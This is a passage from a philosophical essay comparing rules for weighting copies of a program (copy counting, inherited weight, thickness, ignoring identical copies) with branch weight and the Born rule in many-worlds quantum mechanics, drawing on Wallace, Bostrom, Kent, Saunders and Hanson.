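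The two-step case shows how much the language can matter, even when the computers are the same. Suppose one language locates each computer by its position in the room, and the three positions take the same number of bits to specify. A, B1 and B2 then get 1/3 each, as they do under copy counting. Another language might start from the original program and follow the copying. It would take one bit to reach A and two bits to reach either B1 or B2, so the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as inherited weight gives.

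Not every language favours thick machines. A machine with two layers has twice as many descriptions as a machine with one if a description can pick out the computation by pointing to any single layer, but removing a layer need not change the weight if the description picks out the machine as a whole. A reader of Christiano's post also asked whether a language might allow descriptions such as "the nearest person to" an easily described landmark, such as a giant black hole. People who happened to be near the landmark would then count for more.

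Christiano admits he has no idea how to choose a language. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find a counterpart to branch weight, because the squared amplitude for the device reading "up" is the same in every notation physicists use to write the quantum state.

### What a program can notice

The online post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* objects that a program can't detect the thickness of its own computer. The post imagines sticking two flat computers together face to face. The double computer runs the same program as a single one, so if someone ordering a Chinese meal asked how many dishes it wanted, it would ask for the same amount of food as a single computer, even if there were really two people inside.

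The post then adapts the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In the first version, a program knows that it is running either on one thin computer or on two separate ones, with even prior odds. If every computer places a bet, the program does best by betting as if the probability of two computers were 2/3. In the second version, one double-thick computer replaces the two separate ones. Someone who weights by thickness must still assign the thicker computer a probability of 2/3, rising to 10/11 if it is ten times as thick and 1,000/1,001 if it is a thousand times as thick. The post argues for 1/2, because the experimenter now offers the double-thick computer only one bet.

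This explains why the betting odds change when the computers are stuck together, but not what the program should believe. If the experimenter paid the double computer twice, once for each layer, the best odds would go back to 2/3. An Ebborian in Yudkowsky's story similarly argues that the right bet depends on how the person offering it counts Ebborians.

Agents can't detect thickness from the inside, but this is also weaker evidence against weighting by thickness than it seems. Alice can't feel the weight of her branch either, so if undetectable quantities could never matter, the same objection would apply to the Born rule. A defender of branch weight therefore needs another reason to ignore thickness. Wallace's axioms may supply one, because he has already used them against a rule that weights people by their size.

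### Albert's fatness rule

The philosopher David Albert invented the fatness rule as a counterexample to the claim that only the Born rule is rational. As Wallace describes it, an agent multiplies the weight of each branch by the agent's mass there in kilograms, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The joke justification is that "there is more of him" on some branches. Albert asks what is irrational about the rule, though he doesn't recommend it.

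Suppose Alice will win a prize worth 100 if an electron with equal amplitudes for up and down is measured as up, and nothing if it is measured as down. If she weighs 60 kilograms on both branches, the bet is worth 50. If the winner gains 30 kilograms, the up branch counts for 90 against 60, and the bet is worth 60. Alice therefore wants her winning successor to gain weight and her unlucky successor to lose it. But the rule assumes that she doesn't care about dieting in itself, so neither successor has a reason to cooperate. Wallace notes that she would have a motive to hire minders to enforce the diets. This conflict between Alice and her successors violates diachronic consistency.

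The same argument applies to hardware. Suppose a program is about to be copied onto two equally thick computers, and copy A will receive a prize worth 100 while copy B receives nothing. If weight follows thickness, the arrangement is worth 50 to the program. Doubling the thickness of A's computer would raise A's weight to 2/3. The program should then be willing to cut A's prize to any amount above 75 in exchange for the thicker computer, because 2/3 × 75 = 50. If A doesn't care how thick its computer is, it would rather have the full 100.

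Wallace's reply applies to hardware, but with less force, because his defence of diachronic consistency relies on constant branching. A program that someone copies only twice could tolerate an occasional disagreement about wiring. The conflict also arises only if a copy's thickness can change other than by division, as when a technician adds or removes layers. In the four-layer example, splitting B leaves A with half the total, so the program's plans for A stay the same. Alice can change her body mass, but nothing she does can change her branch's total weight.

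A defender could also deny that A should be indifferent. If a thicker computer produces more experience, and A's life is good, then A has a reason to want one. The program could value its future by summing each copy's utility times its thickness, without rescaling the weights to add up to one. It would then agree with A about whether to thicken A's computer. In the example, both would prefer a prize of 75 on a computer twice as thick, worth 150, to a prize of 100 on the original one.

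This removes the conflict but has considerable drawbacks. A program would have to give up nearly half of a good life for a computer twice as thick, without noticing any benefit. It would also need a utility scale with a meaningful zero, to separate the lives that more hardware makes better from those it makes worse. Wallace's theorem doesn't supply one. It fixes how the differences between rewards compare, but adding the same amount to every utility leaves all of Alice's choices unchanged. When the program adds up thickness times utility, the same change can reverse its choices. If every utility were 100 lower, A's life would be worth 0 with the full prize and −25 with the reduced one, and both A and the program would turn down the thicker computer.

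## The view that identical copies add nothing

A program can't detect how thick its computer is or whether there is a second computer in the next room. On the fourth view, an experience counts once, however many computers run it, so a second computer that does exactly the same thing as the first adds no value. The online post *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls this the Ignore-Copies view.

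While A, B1 and B2 run identically, the program therefore has a single successor, and there are no shares to work out. Shares matter once the copies diverge. Suppose A receives a reward, while B1 and B2 receive nothing and stay exactly alike. There are then two experiences, and if each counts equally, A's share is 1/2. If B1 then sees a red screen and B2 a green one, there are three experiences, and A's share falls to 1/3.

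### Reasons to ignore copies

The post begins with the problem of how to count runs of a program when someone slices a computer in half. Someone could saw every domino in a domino computer in half, or work through a program by hand, then make two pencil strokes wherever there had been one, or use a thicker pencil. If these cases have no definite number of runs, the argument goes, the number can't matter.

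*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, lists this kind of splitting as a challenge for anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that a system might contain 7/8 of a subject, 1.34 subjects, or no determinate number of subjects. They think our inability to imagine being such a system is no evidence against the possibility.

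Cases where the number of copies is unclear don't show that the number never matters. It may be unclear how many hills there are in a range, but two hills on opposite sides of a country are still two. Defenders of the view need a reason to ignore a second computer running an identical copy even when it is clearly separate from the first.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) argues in *One Self* that an experience is like a novel rather than a printed copy of one. It "remains numerically one if instantiated more than once", as Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* quotes him. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts, one at a time, until all the matter has changed ends. If you start out as one of these brains, you never seem to move during the operation, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff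 concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the operation is just as compatible with two streams of experience, one for each brain at every stage, whether we describe the brains as changing places or as exchanging their matter.

Wei Dai gives a more practical reason in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. In Dai's example, humanity lives in a simulation, 100 identical copies of the simulation are running, and the organization in charge has almost run out of money. It can either keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai prefers the first option and guesses that most people would. That preference makes sense if the first copy has most of the value.

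The preference would also make sense if each extra copy added a little less value than the one before, so it doesn't show that the other 99 copies are worthless. Some people do think that identical extra copies add nothing. In the discussion of an online poll, *What value extra copies?*, one respondent wrote, "If the copies don't diverge their value is zero."

A commenter on Dai's post argues that indifference between the two options is counterintuitive but not wrong. Indifference looks more reasonable if someone else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. Even then, the commenter prefers either option to a third, in which the organization switches off all 100 copies and spends the money on having a good time. That preference is hard to explain if extra copies add nothing, since the other 50 would keep running anyway.

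### Armstrong's messenger

Stuart Armstrong's *Duplication versus probability* describes a messenger who falls into a deep hole while carrying an urgent message to a general. Pulling a lever at the bottom will create a duplicate of the messenger outside the hole. The messenger could instead break open the lever and use its wiring as a rope, with a 50 per cent chance of climbing out. If the message matters most, the messenger should pull the lever, because the duplicate is certain to deliver it. Armstrong concludes that being both inside and outside the hole is different from having an even chance of being in either place.

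That is right, but it is no argument against giving copies weights. The messenger and the duplicate share a world in which the general gets the message, so if delivery is worth 100 to each of them, the lever is worth 100 under any weights that add up to one. Suppose instead that a quantum measurement leaves one successor in the hole and another outside, on branches of equal weight. The general then gets the message on only one branch, so by the Born rule this option is worth 50, the same as the rope.

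Armstrong's second point is closer to the Ignore-Copies view. Armstrong thinks it is meaningless for the messenger to wonder, before pulling the lever, where they will end up, because they already know everything that will happen. Suppose both copies keep their eyes shut for ten seconds afterwards. They have the same thoughts and the same evidence, so for Armstrong they are the same agent until they look. Anyone who assigns the copies probabilities also has to say what happens to those probabilities if the lever makes one copy and then a million more five seconds later.

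This leaves Armstrong puzzled about quantum mechanics. If duplication has nothing to do with probability, it is hard to see why branch weight should. Yet the world looks just as it would if branch weight were a probability. Armstrong has become less confident in the many-worlds interpretation as a result.

### The conflict with many worlds

The Ignore-Copies post introduces the conflict with a deliberately false description of many worlds, in which one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many identical copies of the observer experience it. If quantum probability worked that way, the number of copies would explain some of the best-tested predictions in science, and nobody could dismiss that number as meaningless. Although the description is false, the post argues that two of the most appealing derivations of the Born rule raise the same conflict.

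The first is Sebens and Carroll's, which begins with two Alices who have identical experiences and don't know which branch they are on. On the Ignore-Copies view, there is only one experience at that point, so neither Alice has anything to be uncertain about. Anyone who holds this view must also reject Elga's rule, for the same reason. If three computers are running the same program, then under Elga's rule the program should prefer a reward for two of them to a reward for one. Someone who ignores copies values the two options equally, as long as the rewarded computers stay identical to each other.

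Perhaps Alice's uncertainty could begin slightly later, when the two Alices have different experiences but neither knows the result. The post's example is a display that looks different on each branch but takes a while to interpret. In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, a bell rings on the up branch and a whistle blows on the down branch, and Alice doesn't know which sound goes with which result. But she could then simply count the different experiences, and according to the post, there is no apparent reason why that should give the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll could dismiss branch counting because there may be no definite number of branches, but the post suggests that there probably is a definite number of distinct experiences.

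*MWI, copies and probability*, an earlier post, raises the problem with a grenade that has a quantum detonator. On one branch it kills the man it is thrown at, and on another branch of equal weight it gives him $100. The man has said that copies he never interacts with are worth nothing to him, so it seems he should be grateful for the money. Wei Dai's comment on the post identifies three intuitions that can't all be right:

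- Copies of us on other branches have value.
- Extra copies of us elsewhere in space do not.
- We ought to value both kinds in the same way.

Another commenter objects that people would react the same way to a grenade with an ordinary random detonator, so their reaction needn't have anything to do with copies. That may explain where the reaction comes from. But if the man believes in many worlds, he can't describe the danger as a chance that he will die instead of getting the money, because on that view both happen. His reason to refuse has to be that he cares about the successor who dies.

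### Twelve computers

Deutsch's derivation, the other one at risk, does not mention uncertainty, so someone who thinks identical copies add nothing might hope to keep it. According to the post, the proof works just as well for classical computers, where it leads to a conclusion incompatible with that view.

Suppose twelve computers are running the same experience and are about to receive rewards. Computers that receive the same reward will stay identical. In the first case, six receive x₁ and six receive x₂. Let V be the value of this arrangement to the program. The post borrows Deutsch's three assumptions and also assumes that swapping the two groups' rewards makes no difference.

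1. **Two equal groups.** As in Deutsch's game with payoffs of 10 and 4, subtracting the sum of the two rewards from each of them gives V − x₁ − x₂ = −V, so V = (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. **Four equal groups.** Split the computers into two halves, then split each half again. By substitution, the value is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4.
3. **Three equal groups.** Call the value of this arrangement v. Now take four equal groups and give them x₁, x₂, x₃ and v. The first three groups are in an arrangement worth v and the fourth receives v outright, so the whole is worth v. By step 2, v = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + v)/4, which gives v = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3.
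4. **Eight and four.** Eight computers receive x₁ and four receive x₂. Call the value U. Then add a second game, in which four of the eight gain y and the other four lose y. There are now three equal groups with x₁ + y, x₁ − y and x₂, and by step 3 they are worth (2x₁ + x₂)/3. The second game is worth nothing to the eight computers that play it, so adding it can't have changed the value.

Therefore

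U = (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂.

If the reward is 60 and the other computers get nothing, rewarding eight computers is worth 40 and rewarding six is worth 30. On the Ignore-Copies view, the two options must be equally good, because each leaves one experience with the reward and one without.

Step 3 contains a small gap. It covers three of the four groups, or nine computers, but step 4 applies the result to all twelve, which assumes that an equal three-way split is worth the same whatever the size of the groups. Someone who doubts this can play the three-group game three times, rotating the rewards among the groups so that every computer receives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ in total. If the groups are interchangeable and payoffs add up, each game is worth a third of that total.

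The view has to reject the substitution assumption. Suppose it values an arrangement at the average reward over distinct experiences. With rewards of 60 for eight computers and nothing for four, the average is (60 + 0)/2 = 30. If y is 10 in the second game, there are three experiences, with rewards of 70, 50 and 0, and the average is 40. The second game raises the value by 10, even though it was worth nothing to anyone who played it. Barnum and colleagues discuss a similar rule for quantum games, which averages over the outcomes that occur and ignores their amplitudes. They suspect that it satisfies all of Deutsch's assumptions, but can't be sure because Deutsch never states substitution precisely. The version of substitution in step 4 excludes this rule.

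### What the twelve computers leave open

The number of computers stays at twelve throughout this argument. In the quantum proof, Deutsch deals with unequal amplitudes by bringing in an auxiliary system and measuring that too, so with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, two outcomes become three. The proof therefore depends on the player not minding the extra branching. The argument about the program needs no assumption about its attitude to extra copying, because the eight computers are already there.

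So the transfer supports weighting by proportions within a fixed stock of computers, but it doesn't determine how the weights change when the stock grows. Suppose six of the twelve computers have the reward, and a technician then copies each of those six. Twelve of the eighteen computers now have it. Their share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under copy counting but stays at 1/2 under inherited weight. If the original twelve had equal weights, both rules are consistent with all four steps above, so those steps don't favour either rule.

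The argument is also less damaging to the Ignore-Copies view than it first appears. For someone who counts experiences, the stock is not fixed, because the second game in step 4 turns two experiences into three. Araújo gives up substitution when copying adds successors, and a defender of this view can give it up here for much the same reason. The drawback is that the program's valuations then change whenever its copies diverge, even if the divergence benefits nobody.

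Short (2021), in *Probability in many-worlds theories*, considers a theory that contains a whole number of copies of each world and lets any world turn into several. He proves that no probabilities in this theory can satisfy three axioms. The first is that probabilities depend only on the present state, and the second is that worlds that don't exist get none. The third is that if a process acts separately on two groups of worlds, no probability passes from one group to the other. If worlds divide as in the two-step case, the third axiom requires the untouched world to keep its 1/2, but the axioms together give each of the three final worlds 1/3. Short points out that we could give up the first axiom and let probabilities depend on history, or give up the third and count worlds. For copies, the first option is inherited weight and the second is copy counting.

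### Bostrom's case for counting duplicates as two

Bostrom calls the view that identical brains share a single experience Unification, and the view that each has its own experience Duplication. His first argument for Duplication is that Unification has ethical consequences he finds far-fetched. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason against making the copy. Similarly, torturing a person would cause no further pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed somewhere else.

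The view faces a worse problem if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If duplicates add nothing, nobody can add a pain or a pleasure to the world, because each one already exists somewhere. Any ethics based on the experiences our actions produce would then give us no reason to choose one action over another.

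Many worlds makes it harder to believe that the universe is small, as a defender of this view might hope. A commenter on the Ignore-Copies post observes that someone could fill a large computer's memory with bits from a quantum random source and run the result as a program. Every program that fits on the machine would then run on some branch. The post's author accepted the point and now hopes that many worlds and the Ignore-Copies view are not both true.

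Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, a few observers measure 3.1, for example because their instruments are faulty. We can still trust our own reading of 2.7, because if that is the true temperature, far more observers see it than see 3.1. But if each exact experience exists only once, there are presumably about as many distinct experiences of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7, so our reading is no longer evidence for either temperature.

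Bostrom allows that defenders of Unification could look for another account of evidence, but thinks any such account would be less natural. He adds that it would be odd for your brain to start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happens to enter a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because some distant brain reached the next state first.

A modified version of the view avoids most of these problems. In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, Tappenden holds that identical brains share one mind, but that the number of bodies matters when the mind divides. Suppose Dr. Evil's original base is on the moon and there are two replicas of it on Earth. On this view, there is one Dr. Evil with three bodies. When he opens the door, he will become two people, one with two bodies on Earth and one with a single body on the moon. Tappenden argues that he should expect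 to see Earth with probability 2/3, as Elga would. The same reasoning gives the eight rewarded computers a weight of 2/3.

*Set Theory and Many Worlds* (Tappenden 2023) extends this to branches. On this account, an observer's body is a set of many bodies that differ only microscopically, and a branch's weight is the fraction of the set that ends up in it. When Alice rolls a quantum die with six equally weighted results, she becomes six observers, each with a sixth of her original bodies. This view keeps the idea that duplicates share one experience but gives up the claim that they add nothing. An extra computer doesn't change the program's experience today, but it does affect how much weight a reward will have tomorrow.

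### Ways out of the conflict

Someone convinced by the Ignore-Copies view could reject many worlds, and while writing the post, its author became less confident in many worlds. Other derivations of the Born rule are still available. Short's, for example, doesn't need identical observers to be distinct. But Short assumes from the start that there is a natural probability distribution over worlds, and the post's author objects that this leaves unexplained why a deterministic theory should have one. Everettians might also adopt the Born rule as an axiom. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that they cannot, because the universal quantum state has no unique set of branches for the probabilities to belong to. If that is right, the Ignore-Copies view would be a serious problem for many worlds. Still, the view rests mostly on intuitions about unusual cases, which seem a weak basis for rejecting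 a theory of physics.

Rejecting the Ignore-Copies view looks easier, since Bostrom's objections count against it whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. The post notes that if we reject it because of many worlds, every measurement that agreed with the Born rule would be evidence about the ethics of copying minds. This inference depends on the assumption that Everettians have no other way to explain the rule.

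A defender could also give up the third of Dai's intuitions and treat branches and copies differently. The weight of an experience could be the total weight of the branches on which it occurs at least once. Alice's successor who sees up would then get 2/3, as the Born rule requires, and a second computer on the same branch would add nothing. Dai worries that treating branches and copies differently makes our values arbitrary. The defender can answer that branch weight is a real physical quantity and that the second computer adds none of it. But this rule fails in an infinite universe, where nearly every branch contains every experience, because every experience would then have a weight of about 1.

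The post's author would most like to derive the Born rule by counting distinct experiences. Counting measurement results alone gives the wrong answer. If Alice measures 3,000 electrons, each with weights of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and nearly all of them contain about 1,500 ups, whereas the Born rule predicts about 2,000. But Alice's surroundings are also constantly branching for other reasons, and some of that branching affects what she experiences. The author hopes that heavier branches might contain proportionally more distinct experiences, but knows of no reason why they should.

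The obstacle is Short's last axiom, which the author finds in some form in most derivations of the Born rule. In the quantum two-step case, A's share of the experiences falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if B1 and B2 have different experiences. Any rule that counts experiences allows this change, but the axiom forbids it, so adapting an existing proof won't work. The closest candidate the author has found is Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which interference from larger branches destroys very small ones, and counting the surviving worlds is meant to give the Born rule. Even if it does, the proposal counts worlds rather than experiences, so someone would still have to show that the number of distinct experiences follows the number of surviving worlds.

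## Whether copies can be counted where branches cannot

Anyone who weights branches but counts copies needs a relevant difference between the two. Wallace's case against branch counting suggests one, since he argues that branches have no definite number. If computers have a definite number, a program could count its copies even though Alice can't count her branches.

### Why branches have no definite number

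*Decoherence and Ontology* (Wallace 2011) lists three causes of branching: deliberate experiments, natural events that work like measurements (such as radiation causing a mutation in a cell), and chaos, which is everywhere. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones, so a slight quantum spread in the state of the air eventually becomes a superposition of different kinds of weather.

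Chaos spreads the quantum state smoothly over a range of conditions, so to get separate branches we have to divide that range into cells and time into steps. We could treat two states as different branches if the centre of a storm differs by a kilometre, or only if it differs by ten, and either choice gives branches that behave like classical worlds. There is also no smallest allowed cell size, because interference between neighbouring branches becomes noticeable only gradually as the cells shrink. Wallace concludes that asking how many branches there are is like asking how many experiences you had yesterday, since you certainly had many but no definite number.

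The total weight of a set of branches hardly depends on how finely we divide them. Suppose the branches where it is sunny tomorrow have a combined weight of 0.7. Whether we divide them into ten cells or ten million, the cells' weights still add up to 0.7, apart from a tiny error due to leftover interference. But going from ten cells to ten million multiplies the number of sunny branches by a million, and the number of rainy ones need not grow by the same factor. Wallace says in his 2026 chapter that even the ratios between branch numbers are unlikely to stay the same when the grain changes.

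A simpler method would be to count one branch for each possible result of an experiment. According to *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), this was the only way to define branching before decoherence theory. Araújo uses the Stern–Gerlach experiment, which measures the spin of silver atoms, to show what is wrong with this method. Atoms with one spin go left and atoms with the other go right. In the original version, they landed on a glass plate, which recorded each atom's position much more precisely than "left" or "right". If every distinguishable position is a result, the experiment has a great many results. A later version replaced the plate with a single hot wire that moves across the beam. Each atom either hits the wire or misses it, which suggests only two results.

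Araújo then imagines a "Frankenstein" version with a glass plate on the left and a hot wire on the right. If the plate can distinguish a thousand positions and the wire registers only a hit, counting results would give the left-hand spin a probability of 1,000/1,001. But the detectors don't affect which way the atoms go. All three versions measure the spin equally well, and the total weight of each spin is the same in all of them.

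Counting the branches that decoherence produces would be no better. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that the number of branches would fluctuate so much that even the statistics of repeated measurements would be unpredictable. Araújo knows of no attempt to calculate the number of worlds in a remotely realistic model of a measurement.

### Choosing a way to count

Kent agrees that there is no known natural way to count branches, but thinks an agent could still adopt a way of counting and stick to it. One of his examples is the "Gell-Mann–Hartle aesthete", named after two physicists who studied how to divide a quantum state into classical histories. She picks a particularly pretty division and counts her future selves by it. She accepts that the division has no fundamental significance, but she needs some way of weighting those selves and thinks hers is as defensible as the Born rule.

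Kent's more serious proposal is to count successors by their states of mind. If a measurement has three possible results, the number of branches with each result depends on how finely the branches are divided, but the agent ends up with one of three memories and so could expect three successors. Cosmic rays and other quantum events inside the brain would produce many more than three states. Kent replies that the agent can have a rational aim without being able to do the full calculation. If Everettians answer that states of mind have no definite number either, their argument depends on a vague theory of mind rather than on the vagueness of branches.

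Memories could also supply unequal weights. In Kent's example of three successors, one of whom then splits in two, the two who remember both experiments could have weight 1/6 each, and the other two 1/3 each. In the two-step case, this method gives A a weight of 1/2 and B1 and B2 a weight of 1/4 each, the same as inherited weight, as long as the programs remember how many times the technician has copied them. But a technician who edited those memories would change the weights.

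Kent also points out that total weight is itself slightly vague. The weight of a result lies within a narrow range, and choosing an exact value within that range is arbitrary. Yet Wallace's ordering axiom requires Alice to rank every pair of acts, including pairs so close that their order depends on the value she picks.

This is a fair criticism of the axiom, but the vagueness of weight is usually far less important than the vagueness of branch number. Take the earlier bet, which leaves the successor who sees down $30 richer and the one who sees up $20 poorer. If down has weight 1/3, the bet is worth a loss of $3.33, and an error of one in a million in the weight changes this by less than a hundredth of a cent. Under branch counting, a grain that put a tenth of the branches on the down side would make it worth a loss of $15, and one that put nine-tenths there would make it worth a gain of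 $25. (Small errors in weight can matter if the stakes are extreme. In Kent's example, a branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ has a utility of −10³⁰, which lowers the expected utility by 100,000.)

Kent shows that a policy of counting can be coherent, but the count depends on a choice the agent makes. Two people with the same information and goals could disagree about whether to take the bet just because they chose different grains. Counting by memory has a similar problem, because someone who memorises where each atom landed on the glass plate has more successors than someone who remembers only "left" or "right".

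### Distant events and the number of observers

The number of observers in a quantum state also depends on how we count people whom a measurement has not yet affected. Before Alice looks at her device, we can write the same quantum state with one Alice, as Kent prefers, or with two, as Sebens and Carroll prefer. Sebens and Carroll defend two by pointing out that some small piece of the detector might be in the same state whatever the result. If each object branched separately, this piece would have branched if we treated it as part of the detector but not if we treated it as a separate object.

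If the whole world branches at once, a measurement in another galaxy can turn one Alice into two without changing anything in her body. Sebens and Carroll remark that in classical physics the number of Alices can't change unless her physical state does.

A technician can add a copy of a program without touching the ones already running, but only by loading the program onto another machine. Describing the positions of the computers' parts in a different way never turns three computers into four, and neither does an event in Andromeda. Kent's question about when Alice became two people also has no counterpart here, beyond ordinary uncertainty about exactly when the second machine started.

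### Counting parts of equal amplitude

Some Everettians think that branches can be counted after all. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, agrees that the usual count fails and adds another objection. No one can perfectly align the device that prepares an electron with the device that measures it, so a real electron always has a nonzero amplitude for each result. The number of branches with a given result depends only on how the apparatus responds to that result. So an electron that is almost certainly up produces the same ratio of up branches to down branches as one that is almost certainly down. As the amplitude for down shrinks towards zero, the ratio stays the same, then jumps when the amplitude reaches exactly zero.

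Saunders wants a count that changes smoothly with the quantum state, and models it on Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases from the 1870s. The exact condition of a gas is a point in phase space, which represents the positions and momenta of all its particles. Every macroscopic condition contains infinitely many points, so counting them is useless. Boltzmann divided the space into small cells of equal volume and counted the cells. Changing the cell size changes the number of cells in each macroscopic condition, but hardly changes the ratio between the numbers for two conditions.

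For branches, Saunders uses cells of equal amplitude. Choose a small amplitude τ and divide the quantum state into parts of that size that don't interfere. If N parts make up a result, their weights add up to Nτ², which must equal the weight of the result. The number of parts is therefore proportional to the weight:

N(up)/N(down) ≈ weight of up/weight of down.

Suppose that up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3, and that we divide them into parts of equal weight τ. If τ is 1/3,000, there are 2,000 parts with up and 1,000 with down. If τ is a thousand times smaller, there are 2,000,000 and 1,000,000. There is no true number of branches, but the ratio is always 2 to 1, apart from rounding errors when the parts don't divide the weights exactly. At any given time τ can't be arbitrarily small, because the parts would start to interfere. Saunders shows that τ can be smaller if we follow the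 branches further into the future, and that the rounding errors vanish in the limit.

This is compatible with Wallace's doubts about ratios. If we can refine the up branches and leave the down branches alone, any ratio of up to down branches is possible. Saunders keeps the ratio fixed by requiring every part to have the same amplitude, so most of the argument depends on whether that requirement is justified.

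Ridley objects that the requirement to count parts of equal amplitude follows neither from Saunders's idea that probabilities are relative frequencies nor from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. Saunders concedes that the charge of begging the question has some merit. One answer is that amplitude determines the branching structure, unlike, for example, the number of four-leaf clovers on a branch. But to explain why parts of equal amplitude should be equally probable, Saunders turns to Deutsch's symmetry argument. The count therefore offers a picture of what branch weight is, but an agent still needs something like the Deutsch–Wallace argument as a reason to bet according to it.

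Araújo raised a related objection with Saunders. If a theory measured the size of states by adding cubes instead of squares, the same method would give a rule with cubes, so Saunders may have assumed the squares rather than derived them. Saunders replies that orthogonality, the mathematical relation that keeps branches separate, is possible only with squares, so replacing them would mean changing quantum mechanics.

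### Counting the worlds that survive

Robin Hanson's mangled worlds proposal gives each world equal weight whatever its amplitude, but leaves out worlds that are too small to survive. Decoherence is never perfect, so a little interference between worlds remains. It is too weak to disturb a large world, but interference from a large world can overwhelm, or in Hanson's term "mangle", a much smaller one. Observers in the mangled world then cease to exist or end up remembering events from the larger world.

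In the earlier example of 3,000 electrons, each with weight 2/3 for up, most sequences of results contain about 1,500 ups instead of the Born rule's 2,000. If there is no other branching, a world with 2,000 ups has 2⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of a world with 1,500, because changing one result from down to up doubles the weight. If interference destroys every world with fewer than 2,000 ups, the typical worlds all disappear. Nearly all the surviving worlds have 2,000 ups or only slightly more, so their observers see about what the Born rule predicts.

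The proposal works only if the cutoff is in the right place. If worlds with 1,800 ups survived, they would greatly outnumber those with 2,000, and most observers would see the wrong frequency. Hanson conjectures that the cutoff is close to the size at which half of the total weight belongs to larger worlds, which is about right in this example. The proposal also requires mangling to be sudden and irreversible, because we never find records of a time when our own world was partly mangled. These are claims about how the Schrödinger equation behaves, so calculations could confirm or refute them without any new physics. In a simplified model, Hanson obtained a close approximation to the Born rule.

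Hanson still has to count worlds that have no definite number. He answers that entropy, a measure of disorder based on the number of possible states, also depends on how we divide up a system, yet thermodynamic predictions hardly depend on the division. This comparison is reassuring if all worlds divide at similar rates, but the Frankenstein detector shows how one result could come with many more branches than another.

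### If branch weight is itself a count

If Saunders or Hanson is right, we can use one rule, counting, for both branches and copies. In the quantum two-step case, we can divide the state into four parts of weight 1/4 each. Two contain A, one contains B1 and one contains B2, so counting gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These are the numbers in Araújo's reversed simulation, which starts with four worlds. The classical version has three computers, and counting them gives 1/3 each. The answers differ only because there are four parts to count in the quantum case and three computers in the classical one.

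Counting also explains Sebens and Carroll's rule for copies on different branches. In the earlier example, one copy of a program was on a branch of weight 0.9 and a hundred copies were on a branch of weight 0.1. If we divide the state into ten parts of equal weight, nine contain one copy each and the tenth contains a hundred, which makes 109 copies. The probability of being the lone copy on the heavier branch is then 9/109, or about 8 per cent, as their rule gives. Sebens and Carroll remark that on their account the Born rule is in a sense "simply a matter of counting", though they add that we don't have to take this literally.

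This weakens the case for inherited weight. Its best precedent was branch weight, which a branch divides among its successors however many there are. If branch weight is really a number of parts, the precedent instead supports counting the parts that exist, and copying a program adds a part.

Saunders's method could be used to argue that weight follows physical extent. Saunders divides the state into parts of equal size before counting, so someone could argue that we should divide computers into equal pieces too, and a machine twice as thick would then count twice. But quantum mechanics supplies a single measure of size for states, the one that the Schrödinger equation preserves. A computer has a mass, a volume, a power supply and a number of components, and the way the program runs doesn't determine which of these should measure the computer's size. Hanson's version doesn't support weighting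 by physical extent, because it counts each surviving world once, whatever its size.

### Which machines have a definite number

In *Decoherence and Ontology*, Wallace uses an analogy that helps show when we can count computers. Thousands of thin slabs of matter are stacked together, each with its own inhabitants. If the slabs have no effect on each other, there are as many worlds as slabs. But if a force between them becomes strong enough, every process extends through hundreds of slabs, and so do living creatures. We can still divide the stack into thick layers, and what happens in each layer is real, but where one layer ends and the next begins is arbitrary.

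The three computers in the two-step case are like the slabs that don't interact. Each has its own circuits and can receive different inputs or break down without affecting the others. Digital circuits also correct small errors by pushing each signal back to a clear 0 or 1, so a slight disturbance doesn't produce a slightly different run of the program. Nothing here corresponds to the spread of states that makes the division into branches arbitrary.

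The computers are quantum objects in a room that is constantly branching, but their relative numbers are still definite. If a finer grain turns one branch into a thousand, there are a thousand rooms and three thousand computers, and a third of the computers are still running A. This ratio stays the same whatever grain we choose, unlike the ratio of up branches to down branches.

The argument from indefinite number therefore gives a program no reason to avoid counting copies on separate, error-corrected machines. It doesn't show that the program should count them either, because a quantity can be definite and still not matter.

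The argument is strong again when we can divide the hardware in several ways, as with the two-atom-thick computer before anyone slices it. Error correction can create such cases too. Suppose that A's machine performs each step on three processors and takes a majority vote before moving on. The processors all do the same work, but none can diverge from the others for more than a step. If we count this as one run, A's share is 1/3, and if we count it as three, A's share is 3/5. Even a full description of the wiring might not settle which count is right. Still, B1 and B2 run on ordinary separate machines, and their shares are equal to each other on either count.

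## Whether a rational agent must be indifferent to being copied

A program can count its copies on separate machines, but the count should affect its decisions only if it can rationally care how many copies there are. Under branching indifference, Alice should not care about extra successors as such. If rationality also required indifference to copying, a program would be making a mistake by paying someone to duplicate its luckier copy, even if the copies were easy to count.

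### Wallace's axioms applied to copies

Wallace wrote his axioms for quantum states, so they must be reinterpreted in classical terms to apply to a copied program. In this interpretation, an act is anything a technician can do to the program's computers, and a reward is whatever a copy receives afterwards.

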